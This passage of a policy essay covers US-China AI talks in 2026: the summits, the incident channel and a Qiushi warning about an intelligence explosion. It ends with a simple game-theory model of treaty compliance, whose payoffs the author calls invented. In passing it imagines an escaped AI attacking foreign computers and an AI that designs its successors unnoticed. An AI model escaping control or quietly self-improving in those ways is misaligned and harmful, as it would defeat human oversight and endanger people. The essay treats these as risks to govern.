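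Governments have so far agreed on much less. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start official talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that these would be the first such talks under the Trump administration. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results.

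The White House gave the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its passage on AI in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, listed eight outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

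| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | No mention |

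The commitments are the same, but the disagreement over the name could cause trouble in a treaty. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A ban on developing superintelligence would leave today's chatbots alone under the definition in MIRI's draft, but it would stop the entire AI industry under the White House's.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An escaped AI attacking foreign computers would presumably qualify. An AI that was designing its successors smoothly might not, since its developers would see nothing wrong. By the time they did, a call might come too late to help. The channel could still prevent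 a war by letting one government tell the other that an attack was an accident. Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Shenzhen and the *Qiushi* essay

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a report carried by The Korea Times, the South Korean news agency Yonhap had understood the promised November exchange to mean this meeting.

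The three accounts of what they agreed there differ in detail. Trump said the next day that the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese foreign ministry's record of the meeting is short and adds little to either account.

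Bessent's version of the promise is valuable if it holds. It seems to go further than Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent's version concerns weapons, so a company could hand all its AI research to AIs without breaking it. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the promise on military AI had nothing to do with that competition. A limit on recursion would directly affect the competition.

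The competition continued as Trump and Xi met. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi had called for cooperation on AI just before Trump arrived. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

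On 16 November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned more directly that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

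Readers disagree about how much the essay reveals about Xi's government. Its publication in *Qiushi* shows at least that the party permits the argument at a high level. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Others think the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" may refer more loosely to a burst of progress. The essay also contains no call for anyone to slow down.

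Chinese companies were meanwhile talking openly about the recursive self-improvement that the essay warned of. Zhipu, a leading developer, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. Such companies seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously but to have given less thought to superintelligence. If so, they might see self-improvement as a quicker way to build products. American companies that understand the danger better have not stopped either, so better understanding alone might not change much.

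### How much mistrust an agreement could survive

In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the United States and China risked driving humanity "off a cliff" and had to overcome their distrust. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would act on it. On this view, each government should want a treaty out of self-interest, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten the country that built it as well as its rival.

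Plenty of evidence suggests that an international agreement could fail. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected further controls on Chinese AI. American officials have similar suspicions about China. Inspections would relieve some of this mistrust, but the same mistrust will make governments reluctant to admit inspectors. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. One such failure might be enough to defeat a treaty against uncontrolled superintelligence.

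These two views are less opposed than they seem, because a government's fear of the technology affects how much cheating it can tolerate. Return to the small model, in which victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0, the status quo 0.5 and a loss of control −4. Let p be the chance that a recursion escapes control and u the chance that the rival is secretly running one in spite of the treaty. Then

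value of keeping the treaty = 0.5 × (1 − u) − 4 × p × u

value of breaking it = 1 − 5p

The second line assumes that the government would finish first, stop its rival's project and go unpunished. A government should keep the treaty as long as u stays below the limit in the table.

| Chance that a recursion escapes control (p) | Highest chance of secret cheating that a government could accept (u) |
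|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 12% | 10% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 59% |

Leaders who put the risk at 30 per cent could sign a treaty with quite poor verification. Leaders who put it at 12 per cent would need excellent inspections, and those who put it at 5 per cent would break a treaty, even a perfectly verified one, if they thought they could get away with it. The payoffs are invented, so the exact limits mean little. Governments would have less reason to cheat than in the table if a secret project couldn't stop the rival's project and would only add a second source of danger.

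Leaders' belief in the danger and good inspection tools can therefore partly substitute for each other. Both were scarce in late 2026. Trump and Xi had shown that they could sign something about AI, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that people near the top of the Chinese system can voice fear of losing control. But leaders can express fear to make a rival slow down, and Bessent's remarks about keeping the American lead are hard to reconcile with a belief that the race itself carries a risk of 20 or 30 per cent.

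A government that believed in the danger but did not trust its rival could still begin with measures that require little sacrifice. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and moving towards the full treaty in stages, as past arms control did. For example, the two governments could define which incidents to report through the September channel and include the start of a recursion among them. They could also fund joint work on monitoring devices without committing to a halt.

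A staged approach takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before they signed START in 1991, and they were counting missiles, which both sides already knew how to recognise. A negotiation of the same length that began in December 2026 would end in December 2035, more than seven years after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
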